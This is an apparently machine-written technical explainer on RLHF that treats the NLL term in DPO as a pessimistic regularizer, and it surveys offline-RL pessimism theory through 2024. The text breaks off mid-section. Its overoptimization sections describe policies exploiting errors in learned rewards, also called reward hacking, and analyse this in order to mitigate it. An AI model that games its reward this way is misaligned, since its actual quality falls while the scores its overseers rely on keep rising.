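# Supervised loss on preferred responses as an implicit pessimistic regularizer in RLHF

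## Background: preference pairs, reward models and overoptimization

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on comparisons. A person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training then makes the language model more likely to produce responses like the preferred one. Developers often train on the sum of two losses. The first is a preference loss, which depends on the model's probabilities for both responses. The second is the likelihood loss from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the earlier stage in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. Here, it is computed only on the preferred response.

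In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) derived this sum from a worst-case problem, in which the learner chooses the model that does best under the least favourable account of human preferences that still fits the comparisons. They interpret the likelihood loss as a regularizer, a term that influences which solution training reaches among those that fit the data about equally well. It is pessimistic because it discourages responses whose high estimated reward may be a mistake.

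### A choice among responses, with a fixed dataset

RLHF treats a language model as a policy π, which assigns a probability π(y|x) to each response y given a prompt x. A response is the whole text, which the model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each of which is negative or zero, so for a moderately long response it easily reaches −50 or lower.

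Theorists treat the choice of a response as a contextual bandit, a simple reinforcement learning problem in which the learner sees a context (the prompt), takes one action (the response) and receives one reward. In the offline version used here, the learner is given a fixed set of N preference pairs and gets no feedback on new responses. Each pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The learner seeks a policy π with a high value J(π), the average of a true reward r*(x,y) over prompts and the policy's own responses, but r* is never observed directly.

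Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually the SFT model. In the textbook pipeline, that model also wrote the responses in the pairs. When it did not, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) recommends first fitting a reference policy to the preferred responses as an approximation. UltraFeedback, a common public dataset, contains responses from a pool of models that includes GPT-4. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who trains a smaller model on such data cannot compute the probabilities that the proprietary models gave to their own answers.

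Comparisons remain in use because many tasks have no answer that a program can check. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses reward models trained on preferences as the main reward for such open-ended tasks.

### From comparisons to a reward

To get from comparisons to rewards one needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response is the logistic function σ of the difference between the two rewards:

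P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r*(x,y₁) − r*(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-reward response has a 73% chance, and with a gap of 3 it has a 95% chance.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 2 and 1 predict the same choices as rewards of 102 and 101, and the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt without changing the predictions. Rafailov and colleagues group reward functions that differ only by such a constant per prompt into one class. They show that all members of a class induce the same preference probabilities and, in the penalized problem described below, the same optimal policy. The ambiguity therefore doesn't matter when choosing among responses to one prompt. But comparisons alone can't show how good a response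 is on an absolute scale, however many are collected, so a method that penalizes high rewards needs a reference point to measure them against.

Fitting a reward model r to the pairs is a matter of maximum likelihood. One minimizes

L(r) = −(1/N) Σ log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)),

with the sum running over the N pairs. A reward model that scores every response alike has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, and the loss falls towards zero as the gaps grow in the right direction. In practice the reward model is usually a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number.

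### The penalized objective and its solution

The second stage of classical RLHF trains the policy to earn a high reward under r without moving far from the reference policy. It maximizes

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where y comes from π. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The weight β sets the price of departure.

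This problem has an exact solution, on which everything later in the subject depends:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z_r(x), with Z_r(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β).

The optimal policy takes the reference probabilities, multiplies each by an exponential of the reward, and divides by the normalizer Z_r(x) so that the results sum to one. A short calculation confirms it. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

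r(x,y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z_r(x).

Substituting this expression for r into the objective for a single prompt gives β log Z_r(x) − β·KL(π‖π_r). Only the second term depends on π, and it reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π_r.

The optimal policy depends strongly on β. Suppose π_ref gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 1. With β = 1, the odds of the higher-reward response under the optimal policy are about 73 to 27. With β = 0.1, they are e^10, or about 22,000 to 1. The formula does not account for the possibility that the gap of 1 is an estimation error.

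The normalizer sums over every response the model could write, so it is infeasible to compute. Classical RLHF therefore uses reinforcement learning to approach the optimum, sampling responses from the policy and scoring them with r.

### DPO and the likelihood term

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, avoids both the separate reward model and the sampling. It takes the rearranged formula for r and substitutes it into the maximum-likelihood loss L(r). That loss contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z_r(x) is the same for both responses, so the normalizer cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

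L_DPO(π) = −(1/N) Σ log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)]).

The quantity β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), called the implicit reward, now serves as the reward. This change of variables loses no generality because, under mild assumptions, every class of rewards that predicts the same preferences contains one member of this form. Each training step pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks incorrectly. Because both log-probabilities depend on the same network, either can still move in the opposite direction.

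The NLL term is the other half of the sum. NLL stands for negative log-likelihood, and the term is

L_NLL(π) = −(1/N) Σ log π(y⁺|x).

This is the SFT loss on the preferred responses in the comparison data. It does not depend on the rejected response or the reference policy. The DPO+NLL loss is L_DPO plus this loss, multiplied by a positive weight. Liu and colleagues call the result Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), an abbreviation that other methods share. The combination is currently used under various names. For example, *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studies DPO with what it calls an SFT retention term.

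### Overoptimization

A learned reward is only an estimate of true quality, so optimizing it hard enough can lower true quality while the learned reward keeps rising. This is called overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it by replacing the human with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they treated as the truth. They used the gold model to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then trained a policy against a proxy. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. More comparison data reduced overoptimization.

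In the usual explanation, the reward loss constrains r only on the responses in the dataset, so the scores of unfamiliar responses are extrapolations, some too high and others too low. A policy that maximizes the score favours responses whose scores are too high, and the harder it is optimized, the more of its responses lie where there is little data to correct the score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, accordingly describes reward hacking (a near-synonym of overoptimization) as a shift in distribution from the responses that people labelled to those that the optimized policy writes. Barla and colleagues illustrate the problem with two actions, one of which has an estimated reward that is slightly higher but far more uncertain. The other action is the sensible choice, but RLHF and DPO both favour the uncertain one because they treat the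 estimate as exact.

Overoptimization differs somewhat from ordinary overfitting. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2025) calls it a counterfactual phenomenon because the learner needs information about what would happen if it gave responses that the dataset does not cover. Held-out pairs from the same source are a poor test for this problem because they can show that the reward model ranks familiar responses well without revealing its errors on unfamiliar ones.

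The KL penalty penalizes the policy for moving away from π_ref, but the closed-form solution suggests that this may not prevent overoptimization. With β = 0.1, overestimating the reward by about 1.4 is enough to make a response with a reference probability of one in a million as likely as one that the reference policy gives almost every time. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, and it did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Huang and colleagues conclude from theory that KL regularization is too weak to prevent the policy from exploiting errors in the reward.

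DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it still overoptimizes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of the penalty strength β, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Quality rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference policy. Runs with a weak penalty were often at their best after a quarter of one pass through the data. For DPO, how accurately the implicit reward ranked pairs had little or no relation to the quality of the model's summaries.

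Besides poor coverage of some responses, overoptimization can also result from a reward model learning a spurious feature, such as length, that happens to correlate with winning in the comparison data. Pessimism about unfamiliar responses less clearly helps in this case, because a reward for length may fit the data very well.

### A wider margin and a less likely answer

In DPO, the problem can appear as a loss that falls while the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected response −52. The policy starts equal to the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss on this pair is 0.69. Training then moves the two log-probabilities to −60 and −80, which are changes of −10 and −28 relative to the reference policy. With β = 0.1, the margin between the implicit rewards is now 1.8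 and the loss has dropped to about 0.15, but the preferred response is about 22,000 times less likely than it was before training.

Log-probabilities of −40 and −60 would have given the same margin and the same DPO loss, but the preferred response would have been 22,000 times more likely than at the start. The NLL term would have been 40 instead of 60.

Since probabilities sum to one, any probability the two responses lose must go to others. Liu and colleagues give an example with three responses and no prompt. The true rewards of a, b and c are 1, 0.5 and 0; the reference probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1; and the dataset is a single comparison, in which a was preferred to b. The DPO loss reduces to log(1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β). It reaches its minimum whenever π(b) is zero and π(a) is not, so a policy that splits its probability evenly between a and c is as good a solution as one that always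 answers a. Under the even split, c has the highest implicit reward despite being the worst response, because its probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.5 and that of a only from 0.45 to 0.5. Nothing in the dataset contradicts this ranking. With log π(a) added to the objective, the only optimal policy is to answer a every time.

The ambiguity in this small example is greater in language, where possible responses vastly outnumber comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) show how infinitely many policies can then share the lowest loss, including some that put heavy weight on responses outside the data. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) identify a related weakness in the penalty. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from an altered objective in which the KL-style penalty counts only the responses that appear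 in the dataset for a given prompt. If some unseen response has a reward at least as high as those of the seen responses, every optimal policy for this objective reduces the probability of each seen response to at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference value.

The likelihood of preferred responses often falls in real training runs. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Such a drop is at most a warning sign, because the lost probability may go to responses that are just as good, perhaps the same answer in other words. Some decline is also expected when the reference policy learned from the preferred responses. Their average log ratio is then roughly minus the KL divergence of π_ref from π, so it turns negative as soon as the policy moves away from π_ref.

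The NLL term counteracts such a drop because it directly penalizes making the preferred response unlikely. Liu and colleagues make the stronger claim that it also mitigates overoptimization. Overoptimization comes from errors in the reward, but the NLL term contains neither a reward nor an estimate of the reward's uncertainty, so it is not obvious why imitating preferred responses should guard against a wrong reward.

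## Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, 2020 to 2022

The link between imitation and a wrong reward comes from offline reinforcement learning, the study of learning from fixed datasets. Medical records and logs of human driving are typical datasets, since trying out a bad policy on patients or in traffic could do harm. These problems usually have many steps, with each action affecting later situations. The contextual bandit of the previous section is the one-step case. Between 2020 and 2022, theorists developed pessimism as a remedy for estimation errors. Most of their reasoning already applies to a multi-armed bandit, in which there is no prompt and the learner picks one of several arms, each with an unknown average reward.

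### Why the best-looking arm disappoints

Suppose ten arms all have a true mean reward of zero and the dataset contains one reward from each, with standard normal noise. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten is about 1.5 on average, so a learner that picks the arm with the highest estimate overestimates its mean reward by about 1.5 on average. With 100 rewards per arm, the average overestimate falls to about 0.15.

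Uneven data cause further trouble because the noisiest estimates stray furthest from the truth. If nine of the arms have 10,000 rewards each and the tenth has only one, the tenth arm wins about half the time, and only when luck has inflated its estimate. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) call this a spurious correlation between the learner's choice and the estimation error. Let μ(a) be the true mean of arm a, μ̂(a) its estimate, a* the best arm and â the arm with the highest estimate. Then

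μ(a*) − μ(â) ≤ [μ(a*) − μ̂(a*)] + [μ̂(â) − μ(â)].

The left side is the loss from choosing â. The error in the first bracket averages to zero because the best arm does not depend on the data. The overestimate in the second bracket does not average to zero, because the same data produced both the estimate and the choice. More data on the best arm shrinks only the first bracket, so the second can stay large as long as some poorly sampled arm might still be chosen.

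### Ranking by a lower bound

The remedy is to rank the arms by a cautious estimate. Hoeffding's inequality supplies one: the mean of n independent rewards between 0 and 1 lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. Subtracting this width from the sample mean gives a lower confidence bound. Here are two arms at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05):

| Arm | Samples | Sample mean | Hoeffding width | Lower bound |
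|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| B | 3 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

A greedy learner picks B because its sample mean is higher, while a pessimistic learner picks A. If B's true mean is 0.90, the pessimist gives up 0.20 on every choice. But the greedy learner risks a larger loss. If both intervals hold, A's mean could be as high as 0.74 and B's as low as 0.12, so the greedy learner could lose up to 0.63. The pessimist can lose at most 0.34, since A's mean is at least 0.66 and no reward exceeds 1.

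In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) give a short proof of the general result. Write μ⁻(a) for the lower bound of arm a, let â now be the arm with the highest lower bound, and suppose that all the intervals hold. Then

μ(a*) − μ(â) ≤ μ(a*) − μ⁻(â) ≤ μ(a*) − μ⁻(a*).

The first step holds because the chosen arm's true mean is at least its lower bound. The second holds because the chosen arm has the highest lower bound. The remaining term is at most twice the best arm's width, so the bound does not depend on uncertainty about the other arms.

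Neither step requires a* to be the best arm, so the argument holds for any other arm in its place. Even when the data contain little information about the best arm, the pessimistic learner does nearly as well as the best well-sampled arm. The corresponding bound for the greedy learner is the width of the best arm's interval plus the width of the chosen arm's interval. Since the greedy learner could choose any arm, a guarantee given in advance has to allow for the widest interval.

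### Coverage of one policy or of all

Coverage coefficients extend this argument from arms to policies. If π_D is the distribution of responses in the data, the coefficient of a policy π is

C_π = max over x and y of π(y|x)/π_D(y|x).

Theorists also call this ratio a concentrability coefficient. It equals 1 when π matches the data exactly and is infinite when π gives responses that never appear in the data. In multi-step problems, the ratio compares how often each state-action pair occurs under the policy and in the data.

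For the two arms above, the coefficient is 1,003/1,000, or about 1, for always choosing A and 1,003/3, or about 334, for always choosing B. If n is now the size of the whole dataset, an arm's Hoeffding width is √(C ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where C is the coefficient for always choosing that arm. Estimating the value of a policy with coefficient C therefore takes C times as much data as estimating one with coefficient 1 to the same precision.

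Jiang and Xie prove a bound of this form for large problems. Let |F| be the number of candidate value functions (estimates of future reward) and |Π| the number of policies that the learner considers. Leaving aside factors for the length of the problem and the size of the rewards, the greedy learner's loss relative to any comparison policy π_cp is at most of order

√(max_π C_π · log(|F||Π|/δ)/n).

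Pessimism replaces the maximum of C over all policies with C for π_cp alone. The pessimistic guarantee therefore requires the data to cover only π_cp, the policy the learner is meant to match (single-policy coverage), whereas the greedy guarantee requires them to cover every policy the learner might output (all-policy coverage).

In some problems, no dataset can provide good all-policy coverage. Jiang and Xie give the example of a decision tree in which every path is a separate policy. With two choices at each of 20 steps, there are over a million paths, so at least one makes up less than a millionth of the data, and its coefficient exceeds a million. Text generation has the same structure, with a choice among thousands of tokens at each step. Single-policy coverage is closer to what real datasets provide. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, gives the example of driving data, which mostly record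 what human drivers do.

A learner that only matches a covered policy can still outperform the policy that collected the data. Suppose the data-collecting policy chooses an arm with mean reward 0.9 half the time and an arm with mean reward 0.1 the other half, earning 0.5 on average. Always choosing the better arm has a coefficient of only 2, so with enough samples a pessimistic learner earns about 0.9, while a learner that imitates the data stays at 0.5.

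The ratio of probabilities can also overstate the problem, because a model may generalize. In the one-step case, a refined coefficient is

max over f in F of (E_π[f − r*])² / E_D[(f − r*)²],

where F is the set of candidate reward models and E_D is the average over the data. It asks how large the average error on the policy's responses can be compared with the error on the data. Suppose the reward is known to be proportional to a single feature, which equals 1 for every response in the data and 2 for every response the policy gives. The two sets of responses have nothing in common, so C_π is infinite, but the refined coefficient is 4. Such a result is only as good as the assumption that the reward is proportional to the feature. Preference data, which reveal only differences between rewards, need yet another version of the coefficient.

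### Subtracting a penalty

Jin and colleagues divide the practical methods of the time into those that keep the policy close to the data and those that lower the estimated value of poorly covered actions. Liu, Lu and colleagues derived their NLL term from the second approach, although such a term looks like an example of the first.

The most direct way to lower the values is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty, as the lower confidence bound does. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early, related method that updates the value estimates more conservatively. In certain settings, this method can find approximately the best policy within the states and actions that the data cover, without assuming all-policy coverage.

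Jin and colleagues then gave a more general treatment with pessimistic value iteration, an algorithm that works backwards from the last step and subtracts a penalty Γ from the estimated value of each action. Online learners, which can gather new data, often add a bonus of the same form to encourage exploration. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes pessimism as the inverse of this logic, since the policy avoids regions where the data are uninformative, even though the true value there might be high.

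The guarantee requires Γ to exceed the estimation error for all states and actions at once, with high probability. Under that condition, the loss is at most twice the total penalty that the optimal policy would meet along its way. When rewards and transitions are linear in a vector of features φ, a suitable penalty is

Γ = c·√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ),

where Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the dataset plus a small constant matrix. The penalty is large for combinations of features that rarely occur in the data. If each arm has its own feature, it reduces to roughly c/√N(a), where N(a) is the number of samples of arm a, which is the same dependence on sample size as in Hoeffding's inequality.

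The penalty should also be no larger than necessary. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls Hoeffding-style penalties overly pessimistic because they assume the widest possible spread of outcomes. Bernstein-style penalties use the estimated variance, so they are smaller where outcomes vary little.

For neural networks, it is hard to obtain a valid penalty for every action. According to Jiang and Xie, a common heuristic uses the network's last-layer features in the linear formula, but the formula's guarantee no longer applies. Another practical method is to train two value networks and take the lower of their estimates. Che points out that this minimum equals the average of the two estimates minus half the gap between them. For estimates of 0.9 and 0.5, it is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Disagreement between the networks thus acts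 as the penalty, without anyone computing a confidence interval.

### The worst case over models that fit

Taking the lower of two estimates is a small instance of a more general approach, in which the learner considers every model that fits the data well and judges each policy by the least favourable one. For a one-step problem, let L(r) be the loss of reward model r on the data and J_r(π) the average reward of π according to r. The uncertainty set U contains every r in the model class whose loss is within ε of the lowest attainable loss. The learner then solves

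max over π of min over r in U of J_r(π).

Jiang and Xie present versions of this method for value functions, following work by Xie and colleagues (2021), and for models of how the environment responds to actions. The proof follows the bandit argument. If the true reward is in U, the minimum over U is a lower bound on every policy's true value. The loss relative to π_cp is therefore at most the gap between the true value of π_cp and its lower bound. With squared-error loss, every model in U has an average squared error of at most about 2ε on the data. Under π_cp, the error is at most about 2εC, where C is that policy's coverage coefficient, so the gap is at most about √(2εC). Since ε can shrink as 1/n, the loss shrinks as 1/√n.

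This method does not require knowing C, which is an advantage over subtracting an error bound computed from the coefficient. Computing that bound requires knowing how often each response appears in the data and how often each policy produces it.

The argument depends on realizability, the condition that the model class contains the true reward. In problems with several steps, the learner estimates an action's value partly from its own estimates for later steps, so the results also assume Bellman completeness. This means that updating any candidate value function by one step must yield another candidate. A one-step problem has no later values to estimate, so the extra assumption reduces to realizability.

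A worst case over whole models can be less severe than a separate lower bound for each arm. Suppose only two reward models fit the data. One gives rewards of 1 and 0 to two arms, and the other gives 0 and 1. Each arm has a lower bound of 0, so separate bounds assign every policy a value of 0. But a policy that chooses each arm half the time earns 0.5 under both models. Its joint worst case is therefore 0.5, because both arms' rewards must come from the same model, and that model has to fit all the data.

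### From a hard set to a soft penalty

A search restricted to U is awkward to carry out, so algorithms usually replace the restriction with a price. The inner problem is to minimize J_r(π) subject to L(r) ≤ L_min + ε, where L_min is the lowest attainable loss. Its Lagrangian is

J_r(π) + λ(L(r) − L_min − ε),

with a multiplier λ ≥ 0 that sets the price of fitting the data poorly. If λ is fixed in advance, the terms that do not depend on r or π no longer affect the solution, and the problem becomes

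max over π of min over r of [J_r(π) + λL(r)].

Dividing by λ gives the equivalent objective ηJ_r(π) + L(r), with η = 1/λ. The minimization is now over all reward models, but L(r) penalizes those that contradict the data.

A bandit with squared-error loss shows how this produces a penalty. Let d(a) be arm a's share of the dataset, and place no limits on the rewards. For a given policy, the least favourable model lowers the estimate of arm a by π(a)/(2λd(a)), so it lowers it most for arms that the policy favours and the data rarely contain. Substituting this model back in shows that the learner scores each policy by its estimated value minus

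(1/(4λ)) · Σ π(a)²/d(a).

The sum measures coverage because it is the average of π(a)/d(a) over arms drawn from the policy. The penalty arises without an explicit estimate of uncertainty, because fitting the data constrains common arms more tightly than rare ones.

With the hard set, the same calculation gives a penalty of √(ε Σ π(a)²/d(a)). The two versions rank policies differently. For arms A and B, with 1,000 and 3 samples respectively, B's penalty is about 18 times A's under the hard set and about 333 times A's under the soft version. The soft version would reproduce the hard set exactly only if λ changed with the policy. Jiang and Xie therefore warn that the version with a fixed λ is not strictly a Lagrangian and that such algorithms need their own analysis.

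Conservative Q-learning, a widely used algorithm that Kumar and colleagues published in 2020, has a similar form. It minimizes a data-fit loss plus a multiple of the estimated values, which pushes the values down. The theory requires the estimates to stay within a region that contains the truth with high probability. Che notes that conservative Q-learning does not enforce this, so the regularization may move the estimates a long way.

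Finding the best policy still means maximizing over policies while minimizing over value functions. In the method of Xie and colleagues, as Jiang and Xie describe it, the learner alternates between finding the worst-case value function for the current policy and reweighting each action by an exponential of its value under that function, as in the solution to the KL-penalized problem. After many rounds, the learner draws a policy at random from all those it has produced. When the value functions are linear, each worst-case search is a convex quadratic program. With neural networks, the search can be difficult to tune, and practical implementations use updates for which the guarantee no longer holds.

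### Pessimism relative to a baseline

A learner can also be pessimistic about how much a policy improves on a fixed baseline policy, written π_base, instead of about its total reward. The objective becomes

max over π of min over r in U of [J_r(π) − J_r(π_base)].

Suppose two reward models fit the data about equally well:

| | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady arm | 0.4 | 0.4 |
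| Uncertain arm | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The steady arm has the better worst-case reward, at 0.4 against 0.3. But if the baseline always chooses the uncertain arm, switching to the steady arm would gain 0.1 under the first model and lose 0.5 under the second, so the relative criterion keeps the uncertain arm. The same criterion keeps the steady arm if the baseline always chooses that one, so which choice counts as cautious depends on the baseline.

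This form guarantees that the learned policy is never worse than the baseline, provided that the true reward is in U and the learner can choose the baseline. The baseline's improvement over itself is zero under every model, so the best worst-case improvement is at least zero, and the true improvement is at least as large. Jiang and Xie credit the general version to Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023). For the loss to be small compared with other policies, the data must cover both the baseline and the comparison policy. If the baseline is the policy that collected the data, its coverage coefficient is 1, so the data always cover it. Cheng and colleagues (2022) used this baseline in Adversarially Trained Actor Critic, an algorithm that compares value functions and does not need a model of the environment.

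Subtracting the baseline also removes the per-prompt constant in the reward, which preference pairs don't determine. Without a baseline or a limit on the rewards, the least favourable reward model could assign arbitrarily low rewards to every response and still fit the comparisons equally well.

### Whether pessimism is optimal

Jin and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm there is a linear problem and a dataset on which its expected loss, divided by the uncertainty along the optimal policy's path, is at least a fixed constant. Their pessimistic algorithm matches this limit up to factors that depend on the number of features, the number of steps and a logarithm of the sample size. They therefore call pessimism minimax optimal, meaning that no method has a substantially better worst case.

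Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, objected that pessimism is not the only optimal approach. They studied bandits with finitely many arms and a family of rules that adjust each estimate up or down according to its uncertainty. Optimistic, neutral and pessimistic rules are all optimal under the ordinary minimax criterion, which considers the largest loss over all possible problems. No algorithm for fixed datasets can be optimal on each individual problem, a standard theorists often use to judge online bandit algorithms.

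Two cases illustrate the symmetry. Both have 1,000 samples of arm A and three of arm B, and A's true mean and sample mean are both 0.5. If B always gives a reward of 1, its lower bound is 0.22, so the pessimist chooses A and loses 0.5. An optimist, who ranks arms by their upper bounds, correctly chooses B. If B always gives a reward of 0, the pessimist correctly chooses A, but the optimist chooses B because its upper bound of 0.78 exceeds A's 0.54, and loses 0.5. Both rules have the same worst loss across the two cases.

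Xiao and colleagues propose a weighted minimax criterion to separate such rules. It accounts for how hard it is to predict the best option's value, and they show it can justify pessimism. In the example, one can divide each loss by the Hoeffding width of the truly best arm. The pessimist's loss of 0.5 occurs when the best arm has three samples and a width of 0.78, which gives a ratio of about 0.6. The optimist's equal loss occurs when the best arm has 1,000 samples and a width of 0.04, which gives a ratio of about 12. The lower bound of Jin and colleagues divides the loss by uncertainty in much the same way, so their optimality claim is compatible with this objection.

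A pessimistic algorithm can maximize worst-case return or minimize worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between a policy's reward and that of the best policy for the same reward model. Maximizing return and minimizing regret are equivalent when the reward is known, but Jiang and Xie point out that their worst cases differ. With the steady and uncertain arms above, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret chooses the uncertain arm five times in six and never falls more than about 0.08 short of the best arm. Always choosing the steady arm maximizes the worst-case return but could fall short by 0.5. Jiang and Xie treat the choice of measure as a design decision and recommend judging an algorithm by the measure it optimizes.

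The case for pessimism is therefore strongest when the data contain plenty of good behaviour and the main danger is that the policy will move away from it. The guarantee is much less useful if the best responses are rare in the dataset, because pessimism steers the policy away from rare responses even when they are good.

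## Two separate lines of work, 2023 to spring 2024: pessimistic theory and likelihood terms in practice

In 2023, theorists extended pessimism from numerical rewards to preference pairs and proved that single-policy coverage is enough for preference pairs too, but their algorithms were impractical for language models. Over the same period, researchers who trained language models added likelihood terms to preference losses for practical reasons, without a statistical guarantee. The May 2024 derivation connected the two lines of work.

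### A good reward estimate and a bad policy

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) showed that a reward model can fit the comparisons well and still lead to a bad policy. They assumed a linear reward, r(x,y) = θᵀφ(x,y), where φ lists d known features of the prompt and response and θ holds their unknown weights. In a language model, the features could be the outputs of the pretrained network just before its final layer, so learning the reward would mean fitting one new layer.

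Let z = φ(x,y⁺) − φ(x,y⁻) be the difference in features within a pair, and let Σ be the average of zzᵀ over the N pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ satisfies

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ w, with w = C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²N)),

where θ* holds the true weights, ‖u‖_Σ means √(uᵀΣu), C is a constant and γ is the lowest slope of the logistic function over the reward gaps that the model class allows. (The full statement adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ, so that its inverse exists.) The left side is the root-mean-square error in the estimated reward gaps across the dataset, and it shrinks as 1/√N.

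A small average error can hide a large error on a rare comparison. Zhu and colleagues prove this with four responses to a single prompt and true weights of (−1, 0.1, 0.9):

| Response | Features | True reward | Estimate if 2 beats 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | about 1.5 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | about 1.4 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | about 0.1 |

All but one of the comparisons are between responses 1 and 2, which differ only in the second feature. Only the remaining comparison, between responses 2 and 3, gives evidence about the first feature. Response 2 has a reward 1 lower than response 3, but under the Bradley–Terry model it still wins 27% of the time. If it wins, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as the limit on the size of θ allows. The greedy policy then picks response 1 and loses 1.0 relative to response 4. With 10,000 pairs,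 the mistaken weight adds only about 0.02 to the root-mean-square error. The greedy policy's expected loss stays above 0.1 however often the dataset repeats the comparison between responses 1 and 2.

The pessimistic version considers every θ within distance w of θ̂, as measured by ‖·‖_Σ. These weights form an ellipsoid that is longest in the directions the data rarely test. Let φ̄(π) be the average features of the policy's responses and v a fixed reference vector. The worst case over the ellipsoid has a closed form:

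θ̂ᵀ(φ̄(π) − v) − w·‖φ̄(π) − v‖_Σ⁻¹.

The second term is the same kind of penalty that Jin and colleagues used for linear problems. In the example, with v = 0 and 10,000 pairs, it is about 100 times as large for response 1 as for response 4. If the ellipsoid contains the true weights, the lower bounds for responses 1 and 2 can't exceed their true rewards, which are negative, while response 3 scores zero. The pessimist therefore picks response 3 or 4 and loses at most 0.1. With enough data, the penalty on response 4 becomes small enough for the pessimist to choose it.

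In general, the pessimistic policy's loss relative to the optimal policy π* is at most

2w·‖φ̄(π*) − v‖_Σ⁻¹.

This bound requires only single-policy coverage, measured by features. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The counterexample is deliberately severe, since the data contain only one informative comparison even as N grows. If a fixed share of the pairs compared responses 2 and 3, maximum likelihood would eventually succeed too.

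The reference vector v is necessary because comparisons provide information only about differences in reward. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them helps estimate the second weight but not the first, so the difference between their rewards is well estimated, but the reward of each response remains unknown. Setting v to the features of one response removes the unknown part, and the coverage term for the other response falls from infinity to 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

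### Confidence sets for general reward models

Fixed features are a strong assumption, since developers usually train every layer of a reward model. Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to smooth nonlinear rewards, but part of that bound depends on the reward's curvature and does not shrink as the dataset grows. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead defined the uncertainty set directly through the preference loss:

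U = {r in G : L(r) ≤ L_min + ζ/N},

where G is the class of candidate reward models and L_min is the lowest loss in the class. For a finite class, ζ is a constant times log(|G|/δ). For an infinite class, a measure of how many distinguishable preference models it contains replaces |G|. With a million models, 10,000 pairs and δ = 0.05, the tolerance ζ/N is about 0.0017 times the constant, while a model that scores every response alike has a loss of 0.69.

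Their algorithm then chooses the policy that solves

max over π of min over r in U of [J_r(π) − J_r(π_base)].

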